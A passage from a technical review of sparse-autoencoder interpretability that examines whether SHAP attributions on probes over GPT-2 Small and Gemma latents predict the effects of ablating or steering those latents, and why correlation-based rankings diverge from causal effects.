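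Anyone who retrains the SAE also has to refit the probe, and should then report the share of top latents that have a close match in the new SAE and the rank correlation of scores among the matched latents. If the share is low but the correlation is high, the method ranks latents consistently, but the list of latents is partly arbitrary. It is then better to describe groups of similar latents than to name individual ones. If training another SAE takes too much compute, a comparison with a second published SAE for the same layer is a rougher version of the same test.

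## Testing a ranking by intervening on latents

Xie and Al-Moubayed's October 2026 preprint contains the most direct test of whether latents with large SHAP values also affect the language model. They intervene on the 116 filtered latents from layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, using sentences from SST-2, a set of single-sentence film reviews labeled positive or negative. They test the signed SHAP values from their two probes, averaged over 2,000 held-out sentences and computed with 100 background texts.

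They compare attributions with measured effects in two ways. Importance faithfulness is the rank correlation between the absolute values of the attributions and the measured effects. Directional faithfulness is the rank correlation between their signed values. Attributions can score well on one and poorly on the other. For example, if four latents have effects of +4, −3, +2 and −1, attributions of 4, 3, 2 and 1 have an importance faithfulness of 1 but a directional faithfulness of 0.4.

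### Editing a latent and measuring the effect

Each measurement takes two runs of the model on the same sentence. The edited run works like this:

1. Run GPT-2 Small up to layer 7 and encode the residual stream with the SAE.
2. Change one latent. Ablation sets its activation to zero, and steering adds a fixed amount to it.
3. Decode the latents, put the result back into the model and run the remaining layers.
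4. At the last token, subtract the score (logit) of "awful" as the next word from the score of "wonderful".

The baseline run also encodes and decodes the residual stream, but without changing the latents. If it used the model's original activations, the comparison would mix the effect of the edit with that of the SAE's reconstruction error. With the reconstructed baseline, the two runs differ at layer 7 only by a multiple of the edited latent's decoder vector.

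The drawback is that both runs start from a reconstruction, which never occurs in the model's normal use. Because the later layers are nonlinear, the same edit could have a different effect on the original activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) avoids this by adding the reconstruction error back after the edit, and Guo and colleagues also keep the error in all their interventions. Keeping the error is a better way to test what a latent does when the model runs normally.

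GPT-2 Small isn't a sentiment classifier, so the test needs a readout such as the model's score for "wonderful" minus its score for "awful". Xie and Al-Moubayed avoid using the probe's output because SHAP already describes it. For ablation, they reverse the sign of the effect, because removing a latent that favours "wonderful" lowers the readout. But two words are a narrow measure of sentiment. A latent that makes the model favour "gripping" over "boring" would appear to do nothing if it didn't change the scores for "wonderful" and "awful".

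To choose a steering strength, the researchers tried 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times the median latent's typical activation on 200 training sentences, using three latents with large SHAP values. Their rule was to use the smallest strength that moved a separate layer-11 probe's probability of "positive" by at least 2 percentage points on average, without pushing more than a quarter of the examples close to 0 or 1. The smallest strength tried, 0.5 times the typical activation (0.33), moved it by 4.3 points. They then scaled the strength for each latent to roughly half that latent's average activation when active. The paper lists as a limitation that the calibration and the test use different readouts.

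*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), a study of image models, uses ablation because it has no strength to tune. Unlike ablation, steering also works on inactive latents. Ablation measures what a latent contributes to a sentence, while steering measures the effect of increasing its activation.

### Zero or mean ablation

Xie and Al-Moubayed ablate latents only by setting them to zero. The usual alternative, setting a latent to its mean, can change which latents look important. Suppose two latents each raise the readout by 0.3 per unit of activation, and each has an activation of 2 whenever it is on. One is on in 5% of texts and the other in 95%, so their mean activations are 0.1 and 1.9.

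| Change in the readout | Latent on in 5% of texts | Latent on in 95% of texts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation, latent on | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| Zero ablation, latent off | 0 | 0 |
| Zero ablation, average size | 0.03 | 0.57 |
| Mean ablation, latent on | −0.57 | −0.03 |
| Mean ablation, latent off | +0.03 | +0.57 |
| Mean ablation, average size | 0.057 | 0.057 |

The common latent looks 19 times as important as the rare one under zero ablation, but equally important under mean ablation. Switching between a zero and a mean baseline changes SHAP attributions in the same way.

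Mean ablation matches Xie and Al-Moubayed's SHAP values more closely than zero ablation does, because those values also measure distance from a mean. It also switches inactive latents on slightly, so it can test their small SHAP values, which zero ablation can't. However, in this example the signed effects of mean ablation average to exactly zero over all texts, so it is better suited to comparisons on single texts than to comparisons of signed averages.

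*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) gives direct evidence on the choice of replacement value for larger parts of a model. It distinguishes two ways an ablation can damage a model's output: deletion, which removes information the model was using, and spoofing, which inserts misleading information because the replacement value either resembles a different input or conflicts with the rest of the activations.

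One study ablated the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 Small on a task where the model has to complete a sentence with the right one of two names. The reference ranking came from replacing each component's value with its value on the same sentence with different names. The ranking from mean ablation had a rank correlation of 0.825 with this reference, compared with 0.590 for zero ablation. The study also searched for the constant replacement value that damaged the output least. For the median component, this damage was only 11% of the damage from zero ablation. Most of the importance measured by zero ablation therefore came from spoofing, where the inserted value misleads later components, rather than from losing the component's information. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) also found zero ablation too aggressive,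 since more components had to be kept to preserve good performance.

This applies only partly to SAE latents. Attention heads almost never output exactly zero, but a sparse latent is zero on most tokens, so later layers often process activations without it. Setting a latent to zero is more unusual if it is nearly always active, or if it normally fires together with others that stay active.

Guo and colleagues tested both zero and mean ablation of latents, and for each compared the change a linear probe implies with the change the model's gradients predict. On Gemma-2-2B, in 67 of 230 latent-task combinations, the gradients predicted a noticeable effect from zero ablation but the probe implied none, because it reads only the last token and the latent never fired there. This problem disappeared under mean ablation, which changes inactive latents too, but the share of cases where the probe and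 the gradients had opposite signs rose from 11% to 29%. A probe can therefore fail differently depending on the ablation, so results for both are worth reporting.

### Results for all 116 latents

Xie and Al-Moubayed's main results come from steering at the last token, the same position the SHAP values describe. An asterisk marks correlations that remain significant after correction for multiple tests.

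| Probe | Score | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Linear | Probe weight | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Neural network | Integrated Gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| Neural network | Gradient×Input | 0.197 | −0.031 |
| Neural network | Size of first-layer weights | −0.011 | – |

SHAP helps only a little in finding latents with large effects. If the scores and effects are roughly normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.256 means that for a random pair of latents, the one with the larger SHAP score has the larger effect about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 116 latents, the 95% interval for this correlation is about 0.08 to 0.42.

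SHAP predicts direction no better than guessing, possibly because signed averages largely cancel when the explained and background texts come from the same dataset. The linear probe's weights do much better, at 0.410, or about 64% of pairs, and require no attribution. Someone who wants to steer GPT-2 Small towards positive sentiment would do better to pick latents by the sign of their probe weight than by the sign of their average SHAP value.

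The importance result may be partly due to how the test scales steering. A latent with large activations is steered more strongly and also tends to get a larger SHAP score, because the score depends on the latent's activations as well as its weight. This would produce a positive correlation even if the probe's weights were irrelevant to the language model. The raw weight does not include activations, which may be why it does worse on importance.

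Ranking latents by average activation alone would show how much of the 0.256 comes from this. Giving every latent the same push would also help, but the study reports this only for a sample of 20 latents. In that sample, SHAP's importance correlation was slightly negative with either kind of push. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* compares its chosen latents with random sets of the same size and similar activation frequency and strength, a control that would be useful here. In all 12 combinations of task and architecture, ablating the chosen latents lowered accuracy more than ablating the matched sets did on average.

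Steering at every token gives similar results. SHAP's importance correlation falls from 0.256 to 0.241 for the linear probe and from 0.279 to 0.210 for the neural network, where it is no longer significant. Xie and Al-Moubayed take these drops as a sign that editing tokens outside the attribution's scope makes the attribution look less faithful than it is. That is plausible, but the drops are small compared with the uncertainty in each correlation.

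### Why "4 of 8" means two results

The two probes give 15 correlations. If there were no real relationships, a 5% threshold would still mark 0.75 of them as significant on average. Xie and Al-Moubayed therefore apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to each probe's tests. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last rank $r$ whose p-value is at most $0.05\,r/m$. All results up to that rank count as significant. If the tests are independent, this keeps the expected share of false positives among the significant results at or below 5%.

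The paper reports that 4 of 8 tests pass for the linear probe. The eight tests are two correlations for each of four scores (SHAP, Integrated Gradients, Gradient×Input and the probe weight). The first three scores are identical on a linear probe, so the same importance result counts three times. Only four tests are distinct, and two of them pass: SHAP for importance and the probe weight for direction.

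Counting SHAP three times happens to leave its corrected p-value unchanged at about 0.011. The uncorrected value is about 0.0056. Among all eight tests, the three copies of SHAP take ranks 2 to 4, so the correction multiplies this value by 8/4. Among the four distinct tests, SHAP has rank 2, so the multiplier is 4/2, which is also 2.

For the neural network, 2 of 7 tests pass: the importance tests for SHAP and Integrated Gradients. These aren't independent confirmations either, because the two methods do the same calculation with different baselines on this network, and the correlations for both probes use the same 116 steering effects. Overall, there is moderate evidence that the size of an attribution is related to the size of an effect, and stronger evidence that probe weights are related to its direction.

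### What the samples of 20 latents add

Xie and Al-Moubayed steered at every token in their ten runs with random samples of 20 latents, so those runs should be compared with the all-token results for 116 latents. The last column shows the results for the first sample of 20 alone.

| Score and measure | All 116 latents | Average of ten samples | First sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SHAP, importance | 0.241 | 0.264 | −0.083 |
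| Linear SHAP, direction | 0.034 | −0.022 | 0.119 |
| Linear probe weight, importance | 0.134 | 0.140 | −0.186 |
| Linear probe weight, direction | 0.356 | 0.320 | −0.011 |
| Neural network SHAP, importance | 0.210 | 0.189 | −0.298 |
| Neural network SHAP, direction | −0.005 | −0.064 | 0.003 |

The averages are close to the results for all 116 latents, but the first sample alone would have suggested a completely different result. None of the 150 tests in the ten samples is significant after correction, mainly because the samples are small. If the true correlation is 0.25, a test on 20 latents has less than a one in five chance of passing even the uncorrected 5% threshold. The paper instead presents the lack of significance as a reason to doubt the positive results.

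A test across the ten samples gives p = 0.004 both for linear SHAP's importance and for the probe weight's direction, but the samples aren't new evidence for these results. Each sample contains 20 latents from the same set of 116. Together the samples cover about 99 of these, and many latents appear more than once. The agreement between samples shows that the results don't depend on a few unusual latents in this set, but it can't show whether they would hold for other latents.

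Among the smaller tests, the one on the 20 latents with the largest positive SHAP scores for the neural network deserves a follow-up. Its importance correlation was 0.771 (uncorrected p = 0.0001), compared with only 0.195 for the 20 latents with the largest negative scores. The linear probe showed no such difference, with correlations of 0.158 and 0.167 respectively.

### Agreement among methods

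On the neural network, the rankings by SHAP, Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input have rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, but their correlations with the size of the steering effects are only 0.20 to 0.28. On the linear probe, where the three methods are identical, the correlation with the size of the steering effects is only 0.256.

Agreement among the three attribution methods is not enough to show that they have found the units important to GPT-2 Small. All three explain the same probe using the same background, so they can agree about the probe and still be wrong about the model.

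### Single-sentence and average SHAP values

Averaging over 2,000 sentences might hide a good match between SHAP and the effects on individual sentences. To check this, Xie and Al-Moubayed took 100 sentences and compared each latent's SHAP value on the sentence (local SHAP) with its average score (global SHAP). For each sentence, they combined the 20 latents with the largest local values and the 20 with the largest global scores, removing duplicates. They then ablated each of these latents to zero in that sentence and computed the correlations within the sentence.

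| Candidates | Measure | Linear, local | Linear, global | Network, local | Network, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Importance | 0.414 | −0.269 | 0.345 | −0.223 |
| All | Direction | 0.135 | −0.158 | 0.102 | −0.239 |
| Active only | Importance | 0.202 | 0.285 | 0.077 | 0.371 |
| Active only | Direction | 0.144 | −0.311 | 0.094 | −0.438 |

With all candidates included, local SHAP did better on importance in all 100 sentences. Most of this advantage is an activity confound. Many latents with large global scores are inactive in any given sentence, so ablating them has no effect. Local SHAP gives inactive latents small values, which improves its score, but the SAE activations already show which latents are inactive.

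The choice of candidates further biases the comparison against global SHAP. A latent with a low global score can enter the set only if it has a high local value, which usually means it is active. The low-scoring latents in the set are therefore mostly active, while many of the high-scoring ones are inactive. This alone could produce the correlation of −0.269, so the result doesn't show that global SHAP is worse than guessing in general.

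When Xie and Al-Moubayed kept only the active candidates, the advantage in importance disappeared. Global SHAP did slightly better for the linear probe, though not significantly (p = 0.066), and clearly better for the neural network (0.371 against 0.077). They suggest that averaging preserves information about which latents matter consistently.

They also tried to measure the confound by checking whether local SHAP's lead was larger in sentences with more inactive candidates. The share of active candidates explained only 2% of the variation in the lead between sentences for the linear probe and 8% for the neural network. This is weak evidence of how much of the average lead comes from inactive latents. If every sentence had the same share of inactive candidates, those candidates could produce the whole lead while their share explained none of its variation. A more useful check kept all candidates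 but controlled for activation strength. Local SHAP still had importance correlations of 0.184 and 0.150, so it may contain a little information beyond activity.

Local SHAP still predicts direction better than global SHAP when only active latents count, but its correlations are low, at 0.144 and 0.094. Most of the gap comes from global SHAP getting the direction wrong more often than chance. Reversing the sign of every global score would give correlations of 0.311 and 0.438, higher than local SHAP's. The paper concludes that averaging destroys directional information, but the global scores seem to contain it with the wrong sign. The sign could be reversed if the background sample had too many texts that activate certain latents.

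This also affects how to read the p-values, which are below $10^{-15}$. The 100 sentences have different ablation effects but share one set of global scores, computed from 100 background texts. If that background gave some latents the wrong sign, the same error would count against global SHAP across many sentences. Redrawing the background, as proposed earlier, would show whether averaging generally produces wrong signs or did so only with this sample.

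Including the probe weights in this comparison would also help. When a latent is active, its local SHAP value on the linear probe usually has the same sign as its weight. The SHAP values' advantage in predicting direction may therefore come from the weight alone, which predicted direction well in the steering test.

### Sentences with a known change in sentiment

A weak correlation on natural sentences could mean that the attributions are poor or that the test can't detect good ones. Xie and Al-Moubayed therefore made pairs of sentences in which they knew what had changed. For deletions, they took sentences with exactly one word from a list of sentiment words and removed that word, so "A charming story about two brothers" would become "a story about two brothers". For insertions, they added a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a sentence with no words from the list.

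The readout moved in the expected direction in 77% of deletions and 70% of insertions. This is clearly better than chance, but the readout still gets the direction wrong in about a quarter of the cases where the correct direction is known. Errors like these would also weaken the correlations in the other tests, even if the attribution method were perfect.

The next step was to measure how well each score picked out the latents whose activation had changed between the two sentences. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen changed latent scores higher than a randomly chosen unchanged one, where 0.5 is chance. Another test was to ablate each candidate latent in the edited sentence, measure how much of the edit's effect came from it, and correlate that amount with the scores.

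| Edit | Score | AUROC | Correlation with ablation effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Local SHAP | 0.520 | 0.254 |
| Deletion | Global SHAP | 0.509 | 0.163 |
| Deletion | Probe weight | 0.503 | −0.099 |
| Insertion | Local SHAP | 0.792 | 0.536 |
| Insertion | Global SHAP | 0.792 | 0.458 |
| Insertion | Probe weight | 0.610 | 0.167 |

Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that attribution detects the presence of a latent's influence more reliably than its absence. They suggest that a deletion changes many latents, each by too little to detect. Consistent with this, they found that the activations of the 20 latents with the largest global scores were almost unrelated to whether a sentence contained a word from the list (the average correlation was 0.063 in magnitude), so removing such a word needn't switch off any one of them. But they don't report how many latents changed or by how much, which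 would be the direct evidence.

The local SHAP result has a simpler explanation. The test uses the edited sentence, where a latent that responded to a deleted word is inactive. The example latent from the background section has a SHAP value of 1.52 when active but −0.08 when inactive, which is similar to the values of all the other inactive latents.

This can't be the whole explanation, because global SHAP shows the same asymmetry, with 0.509 for deletions and 0.792 for insertions. A latent's global score is the same in every sentence, whether or not the latent is active there.

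For global SHAP, the asymmetry must come from how Xie and Al-Moubayed constructed the two kinds of pair, not from the difference between presence and absence. Swapping the two sentences in an insertion pair turns the edit into a deletion of the clause "it was wonderful." The same latents change and their global scores stay the same, so the AUROC would still be 0.792.

An insertion adds a whole clause, with nearly the same wording every time, at the end of the sentence, where the study reads the latents. A deletion removes one word, usually earlier in the sentence, and often leaves the last token unchanged. The added clause may activate many common latents, which also tend to have large global scores. This would fit the finding that local and global SHAP have the same AUROC for insertions, where scoring latents on the particular sentence didn't help.

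Swapping the insertion pairs would also be a good test for local SHAP. If its AUROC fell well below 0.792, inactive latents would be part of the problem. One could also score the deletion pairs on the original sentence, where the relevant latents are still active. Adding activation frequency as a baseline would show whether reaching 0.792 requires attribution.

### A probe test on a larger model

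Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They told the model to answer factual statements deceptively with "True" or "False" and studied a published linear probe for truth. The probe reads the residual stream directly, so they ranked the latents by how closely each decoder vector aligns with the probe's weights. They also used gradients to rank the latents by how sensitive the model's choice between the two answers was to each one. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 latents.

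They then ablated sets of latents by subtracting their contributions from the residual stream. Removing 16 latents near the top of both rankings flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing the same number from the top of the probe's ranking alone flipped about 6%, and removing random latents flipped 1%. The model gave valid answers throughout. Some of the shared latents' advantage is unsurprising, because the second ranking uses the gradient of the same output that the ablation changes.

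Tiwari and colleagues also selected 16 latents using both their alignment with the probe and their activations. Ablating these flipped 17.6% of the answers, while ablating the 16 latents with the best alignment alone flipped 6.1%. This comparison is more relevant to SHAP because, for a linear probe, alignment times activation is a latent's SHAP value with an all-zero background. The selection method trains a sparse mask to reproduce the probe's output, so it isn't SHAP, but the result supports the idea that a probe's weights alone are a poor guide to importance and that including activations helps. In Xie and Al-Moubayed's linear results, SHAP also had a higher importance correlation than the weights, although the difference is small enough that it could be chance.

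### Limits of the evidence

Xie and Al-Moubayed's study has no known peer-reviewed version, and it covers only one task and one layer of a small language model from 2019. The SAE comes from a set that OpenAI released in 2024, according to Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder for GPT2-Small* page. Similar-looking latents in another SAE may not have similar effects. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) describes the stability of a latent's causal role across families of SAEs as previously untested. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* offers a way to check it by ablating a latent in one SAE and its closest match in another, then comparing the two changes in the model's output. It also tries replacing the match with several latents, in case the second SAE has split one latent into many.

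Steering was the only intervention applied to all 116 latents. The ablation results come from a sample of 20 latents and from the tests on single sentences and edited pairs, and they all use zero ablation. Repeating the test with mean ablation on every latent would use the same baseline as SHAP and avoid relying on a small sample.

Finally, the study computes SHAP values for a linear probe but tests their ranking by intervening on latents in GPT-2 Small. The SHAP values are exact for the probe and the chosen background, so the weak correlations can't come from errors in computing them. The correlations could be weak because of the averaging, because the readout covers only two words, or because GPT-2 Small uses the latents differently from the probe, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

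## Why attribution and causal effect come apart

A SHAP value can exactly measure a latent's effect on a probe without accurately predicting its effect on the language model. If a latent has a SHAP value of 1.52 on a linear probe, setting that latent to its background mean lowers the probe's log-odds by exactly 1.52. The same change may not make GPT-2 Small less likely to output "wonderful", and the weak correlations in Xie and Al-Moubayed's steering tests suggest that SHAP values predict such effects poorly.

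### The steps from a SHAP value to an effect

A SHAP value predicts the effect of an intervention only if the value describes the probe correctly, the language model uses the latents as the probe does, the intervention acts at the tokens the attribution covers, and the SAE's reconstruction behaves like the real activation.

SHAP values are exact for a linear probe, but DeepExplainer only approximates them for a small neural network. Even an exact Shapley value can differ from the effect of changing one latent, because it averages that latent's contribution over coalitions of the other latents. In the earlier example of a unit that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) with inputs 2 and 1, latent 1 has a Shapley value of 1.5, but setting it to zero while latent 2 stays on lowers the output by 2.

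Inferences from the probe to the language model are less certain, because the probe learns which latents correlate with a human label, while GPT-2 Small learned to predict the next token. If positive reviews contain more exclamation marks, for example, the probe may give a positive weight to a latent for exclamation marks, even if GPT-2 Small uses that latent only to predict punctuation.

The probe and the ablation can also act on different token positions. Suppose a latent fires on "dull" in the middle of a sentence but is off at the last token. Its SHAP value for a probe on the last token is then close to zero. Ablating the latent at every token still removes its contribution at "dull", and attention can carry that change to the last token. Xie and Al-Moubayed avoid this mismatch in their main steering test by editing only the last token, but their ablations act at every token.

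They also edit the SAE's reconstruction instead of the real activation. Suppose a later unit computes ReLU(s − 1), where s is 1.5 with the real activation and 0.8 with the reconstruction. Removing a latent that contributes 0.4 to s lowers the unit's output from 0.5 to 0.1 in the real model. With the reconstruction, the output is 0 before and after the removal, so the latent appears to have no effect.

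Using a linear probe avoids having to approximate SHAP, and steering only at the last token removes the mismatch of positions. Adding the SAE's reconstruction error back removes a third problem. No such choice guarantees that the language model uses the same features as the probe.

### What observed activations can't determine

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that observational evidence alone can't support a claim about an intervention. For example, an accurate probe for refusal shows that one can decode refusal from a layer, but not that the model computes refusal there. An intervention that changes how often the model refuses supports a stronger claim, but only for the tested conditions. It also doesn't show that the edited component is the only mechanism behind refusal.

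In an October 2026 preprint, Guo and colleagues make this argument precise for SAE latents. They write $H$ for a prompt's activations at one layer, at every token after the first, and $F(H)$ for the output that the remaining layers compute from them. An intervention adds a change $\Delta(H)$ to the activations. Its first-order effect, averaged over prompts, is the intervention attribution:

$$\alpha(\Delta) = E\big[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\big]$$

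Here $\nabla F$ is the gradient of $F$. Could someone with only activations and outputs from ordinary prompts work out $\alpha$?

Observed data don't, in general, determine the effect of changing a coordinate. Suppose the second coordinate, $x_2$, is 1 on every observed prompt. One model computes $F = x_1$ and another computes $F = x_1 + 5(x_2 - 1)$. Their outputs are identical on these prompts because the extra term is zero. But raising $x_2$ by 1 has no effect in the first model and adds 5 to the output of the second. The 5 could be any other number, including a negative one, so the observed data don't determine even the direction of the effect.

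The general result has the same form. Let $V$ be the set of directions that one can build from differences between observed activations, let $a$ be one observed activation, and let $\zeta$ be a vector at right angles to everything in $V$. The response function

$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta^\top (x - a)$$

equals $F$ on every observed activation. Every correlation, class difference and probe weight therefore stays the same when $F_\zeta$ replaces $F$. The intervention attribution, however, changes by $\bar u^\top\zeta$, where $\bar u$ is the average change that the intervention makes. If $\bar u$ lies even partly outside $V$, one can choose $\zeta$ to give the attribution any value at all.

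Guo and colleagues' experiments easily meet the condition. They analyse prompts in groups with the same task, answer and length, and no group in the test data has more than 11 prompts. The activations in a group therefore differ in at most ten independent directions, out of thousands. In the median case, more than 99.9% of a steering vector's length lies outside those directions.

The theorem matters less for large samples than for small ones. GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 dimensions at each token, and Xie and Al-Moubayed have 47,144 training sentences, so their last-token activations probably vary in every direction, which would leave no direction at right angles to $V$. Another response function could still match at every observed point and have different slopes there, but it would have to bend sharply between the points.

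### Applying the result to SHAP

Guo and colleagues don't discuss SHAP, but their result can be applied to it. SHAP on a separately fitted probe uses recorded activations, the labels that trained the probe, and a background sample. Replacing $F$ with $F_\zeta$ changes none of these, so every SHAP value stays the same even though the effect of steering changes.

An even simpler argument, which doesn't depend on the sample size, applies to Xie and Al-Moubayed's probes. Guo and colleagues assume that the probe's target comes from the model's own output, but these probes predict sentiment labels written by people. None of the calculations for the probes, the SHAP values or the ranking of latents uses the layers after layer 7. If those layers were given random weights, the results of these calculations would stay the same, but the effects of steering would be completely different.

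The two rankings may still be related in a real model. Training fits the later layers to the earlier ones, so a latent that carries sentiment is a reasonable place to look for an effect on sentiment words. But the strength of that relationship has to be measured, and calculating the SHAP values more accurately can't make it stronger.

The model game doesn't have this limitation, because its values come from running the later layers. When every other latent is present, the gain from adding latent $j$ equals the drop in output from ablating it. The Shapley value averages this gain with the gains in smaller coalitions, so it can differ from the effect of ablation. It also uses only two states of each latent, present and removed, so it doesn't show what happens when steering pushes a latent above its usual activation.

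### Three sources of the gap

People use observational data to predict causal effects, even though the data may not determine them. To measure the error in these predictions, Guo and colleagues use a linear probe that predicts the output from a latent's score, which is the projection of the last token's activation onto the latent's decoder vector. They multiply the probe's slope by the average change in that score to get the probe-implied change, $\rho$.

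The difference between $\rho$ and $\alpha$ has three parts. Let $b$ be a least-squares slope of the output on all the activations, and let $\gamma$ be the model's mean gradient. Natural prompts seldom change one direction alone, so let $q$ be the change in the full activation that usually accompanies the intervention's change in the score. The probe-implied change is then $q^\top b$. The attribution is $\bar u^\top\gamma + e$, where $e$ measures whether the size of the change and the model's sensitivity vary together across prompts. Subtracting one from the other gives

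$$\rho - \alpha = \underbrace{q^\top(b-\gamma)}_{\text{Stein residual}} + \underbrace{(q-\bar u)^\top\gamma}_{\text{omitted-variable term}} - \underbrace{e}_{\text{edit-gradient covariance}}$$

The Stein residual appears when the output is a nonlinear function of the activations. Suppose an activation $x$ is −1 or 1 equally often and the output is $x^3$. The line through the two observed points has a slope of 1, but the gradient is $3x^2$, which is 3 at both points. The probe therefore implies an effect of 1 per unit, while the attribution is 3. The residual is zero if the output is a linear function of the activations or if the activations follow a normal distribution, but activations built from sparse latents are far from normal.

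The omitted-variable term appears when the intervention breaks a correlation that always holds in real text. Suppose $H = (X, X)$, two latents that always have the same activation, and the output is $F = x_2$. A probe on the first latent has a slope of 1, because the output equals that latent's activation in real text. This slope implies that steering the latent by one unit raises the output by 1. But steering the first latent leaves the second unchanged, so the output doesn't change. If a probe gave all its weight to the first latent, SHAP would credit that latent with every prediction.

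The covariance between edit and gradient matters for ablation, which makes a large change where a latent is very active and none where it is off. Suppose a latent is 0 or 2 equally often and the output is $x^2/4$. Ablation changes the activation by −1 on average and the probe's slope is ½, so the effect predicted from the probe is −½. The gradient is 1 when the latent is on and 0 when it is off, so multiplying each edit by its gradient gives −2 and 0, and the attribution is their average, −1. The covariance is zero for steering by a fixed amount, because the edit doesn't vary.

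The last column of the table gives the actual effect of the full intervention, which Guo and colleagues don't report for these examples.

| Source of the gap | Activations | Output | Intervention | Probe implies | Attribution | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual | −1 or 1 | $x^3$ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Omitted variable | $(X, X)$ | $x_2$ | Add 1 to the first latent | 1 | 0 | 0 |
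| Edit-gradient covariance | 0 or 2 | $x^2/4$ | Set to 0 | −½ | −1 | −½ |

In the ablation example, the probe gives the exact effect and the attribution is twice as large as it should be. The probe's line connects the on and off states, and ablation moves the latent from one to the other. The gradient describes only the start of that move. So a gap between $\rho$ and $\alpha$ isn't always due to an error in the probe, and first-order predictions also need to be checked against the real intervention.

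SHAP on a linear probe is closely related to $\rho$, because the negative of a latent's SHAP value is the effect the probe predicts for mean-ablating that latent on one text. Guo and colleagues fit a separate probe to each latent, while Xie and Al-Moubayed fit one probe to all the latents together. A joint fit can reduce the omitted-variable term because it takes the other latents into account, but it can't separate two latents that are always equal.

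### How large the gap is in language models

Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with one public SAE. Their eleven tasks include naming capitals, giving antonyms, continuing a pattern and adding numbers. The output is the log-probability of the correct answer, measured in standard deviations for the task. They used 7,063 prompts to select latents and 1,755 others to measure effects.

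FDFI, a feature-importance method that allows for dependence between features, selected the candidate latents. For these latents, the attribution of a unit of steering was typically only a few percent of the probe's coefficient.

| Model | Latent–task pairs | Median attribution as a share of the probe coefficient | Median if sampling noise were the only cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46 | 4.6% | 22.6% |
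| Gemma-2-2B | 230 | 3.2% | 8.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 457 | 2.8% | 6.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 | 3.2% | 17.0% |

The last column comes from a simulation in which the true coefficient and attribution are equal. Even there, the estimated coefficients are often much too large because each group contains few prompts. The observed ratios were lower than all 20,000 simulated medians for each model, so the gap is real, though noise could account for a good part of its size. Tests on individual pairs found a clear gap in 227 of the 756.

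Noise is an even bigger problem when comparing signs. The coefficient and the attribution had opposite signs in 22% to 36% of pairs, but noise alone would have produced 39% to 45%. The 141 pairs in which both numbers differed clearly from zero are better evidence, and 27 of them had opposite signs.

### Predicting real interventions

A small attribution could also mean that the gradients are wrong, so Guo and colleagues compared the predictions from both the attribution and the probe coefficient with the effects of interventions. They steered with 380 latents that had large probe coefficients, moving each by a quarter of the standard deviation of its score. The attribution was closer to the measured effect than the coefficient was in all 380 cases, with a median error within 0.1% of that effect. This is mostly a check on the calculation, because the median change in the answer's probability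 was less than 0.1%, and a correct gradient has to be accurate for changes that small.

The attribution is less accurate for larger steering steps. When the FDFI-selected latents were steered by each latent's largest recorded activation, the attribution still had the right sign in 95% to 98% of cases, but it was off by more than half its own size in 4% to 24%, depending on the model. At five times the largest activation, the error was that large in 65% to 74% of cases. People often steer by multiples of the largest activation, so they may be working in the range where a gradient at the starting point is unreliable.

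The gap between the gradient and the probe in predicting the direction of an effect was clearest for ablation. When ablating a single latent had some effect, the gradient predicted the direction correctly in 91% to 97% of cases and the probe in 17% to 35%. The probe scored below 50% partly because it predicts no change whenever the latent is inactive at the last token, and a prediction of no change counts as wrong. The gradient predicted the size of the effect less consistently. Within a task, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.94 for GPT-2 and 0.97 for Llama, but only 0.60 and 0.57 for the two Gemma models.

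A probe could avoid this problem by using all the tokens. When Guo and colleagues tried probes on activations averaged over the prompt, the share of pairs in which the probe missed the ablation entirely fell to 2% or less. But these probes still overstated the effects, and their predictions had the opposite sign to the attribution in 16% to 54% of cases. Using all the tokens therefore doesn't ensure that the probe and the language model use a latent in the same way.

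### Choosing latents by their attribution

The gap matters in practice if it leads people to choose the wrong latents. Guo and colleagues checked which rankings put the latent with the strongest steering effect first in 28 combinations of model and task. When they steered by one standard deviation, the attribution ranked that latent first in all 28 combinations, FDFI in 4 and the probe coefficient in 2. Random choice would pick it in about 3. When they steered by five times the largest activation, the attribution ranked it first in only 5, which is hardly better than chance.

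They also used six rules to choose sets of up to ten latents, ablated each set on prompts that the attribution rule hadn't used, and compared the sizes of the average effects. Sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, a rank test or probe coefficient in all 28 combinations, and larger effects than those chosen by the difference between class means in 24. They had larger effects than FDFI's sets in 23, but the overall difference was uncertain, and FDFI's sets had the larger effect on average in Gemma-2-2B.

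Part of this advantage may come from how the rules handle signs. The attribution rule selects the set with the largest total predicted effect, so it favours latents that push the answer in the same direction. The other rules rank latents by the absolute size of a score, so a set can contain latents whose effects cancel. The comparison would be fairer if the correlation and coefficient rules chose only latents with the same sign.

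Guo and colleagues didn't test SHAP, either as one of the six rules or in their other experiments. Their results show how much linear probes can differ from the effects of interventions, but the percentages don't apply to SHAP rankings. Mean absolute SHAP on a joint probe could be added to the comparison as a seventh rule.

### Feature splitting and absorption

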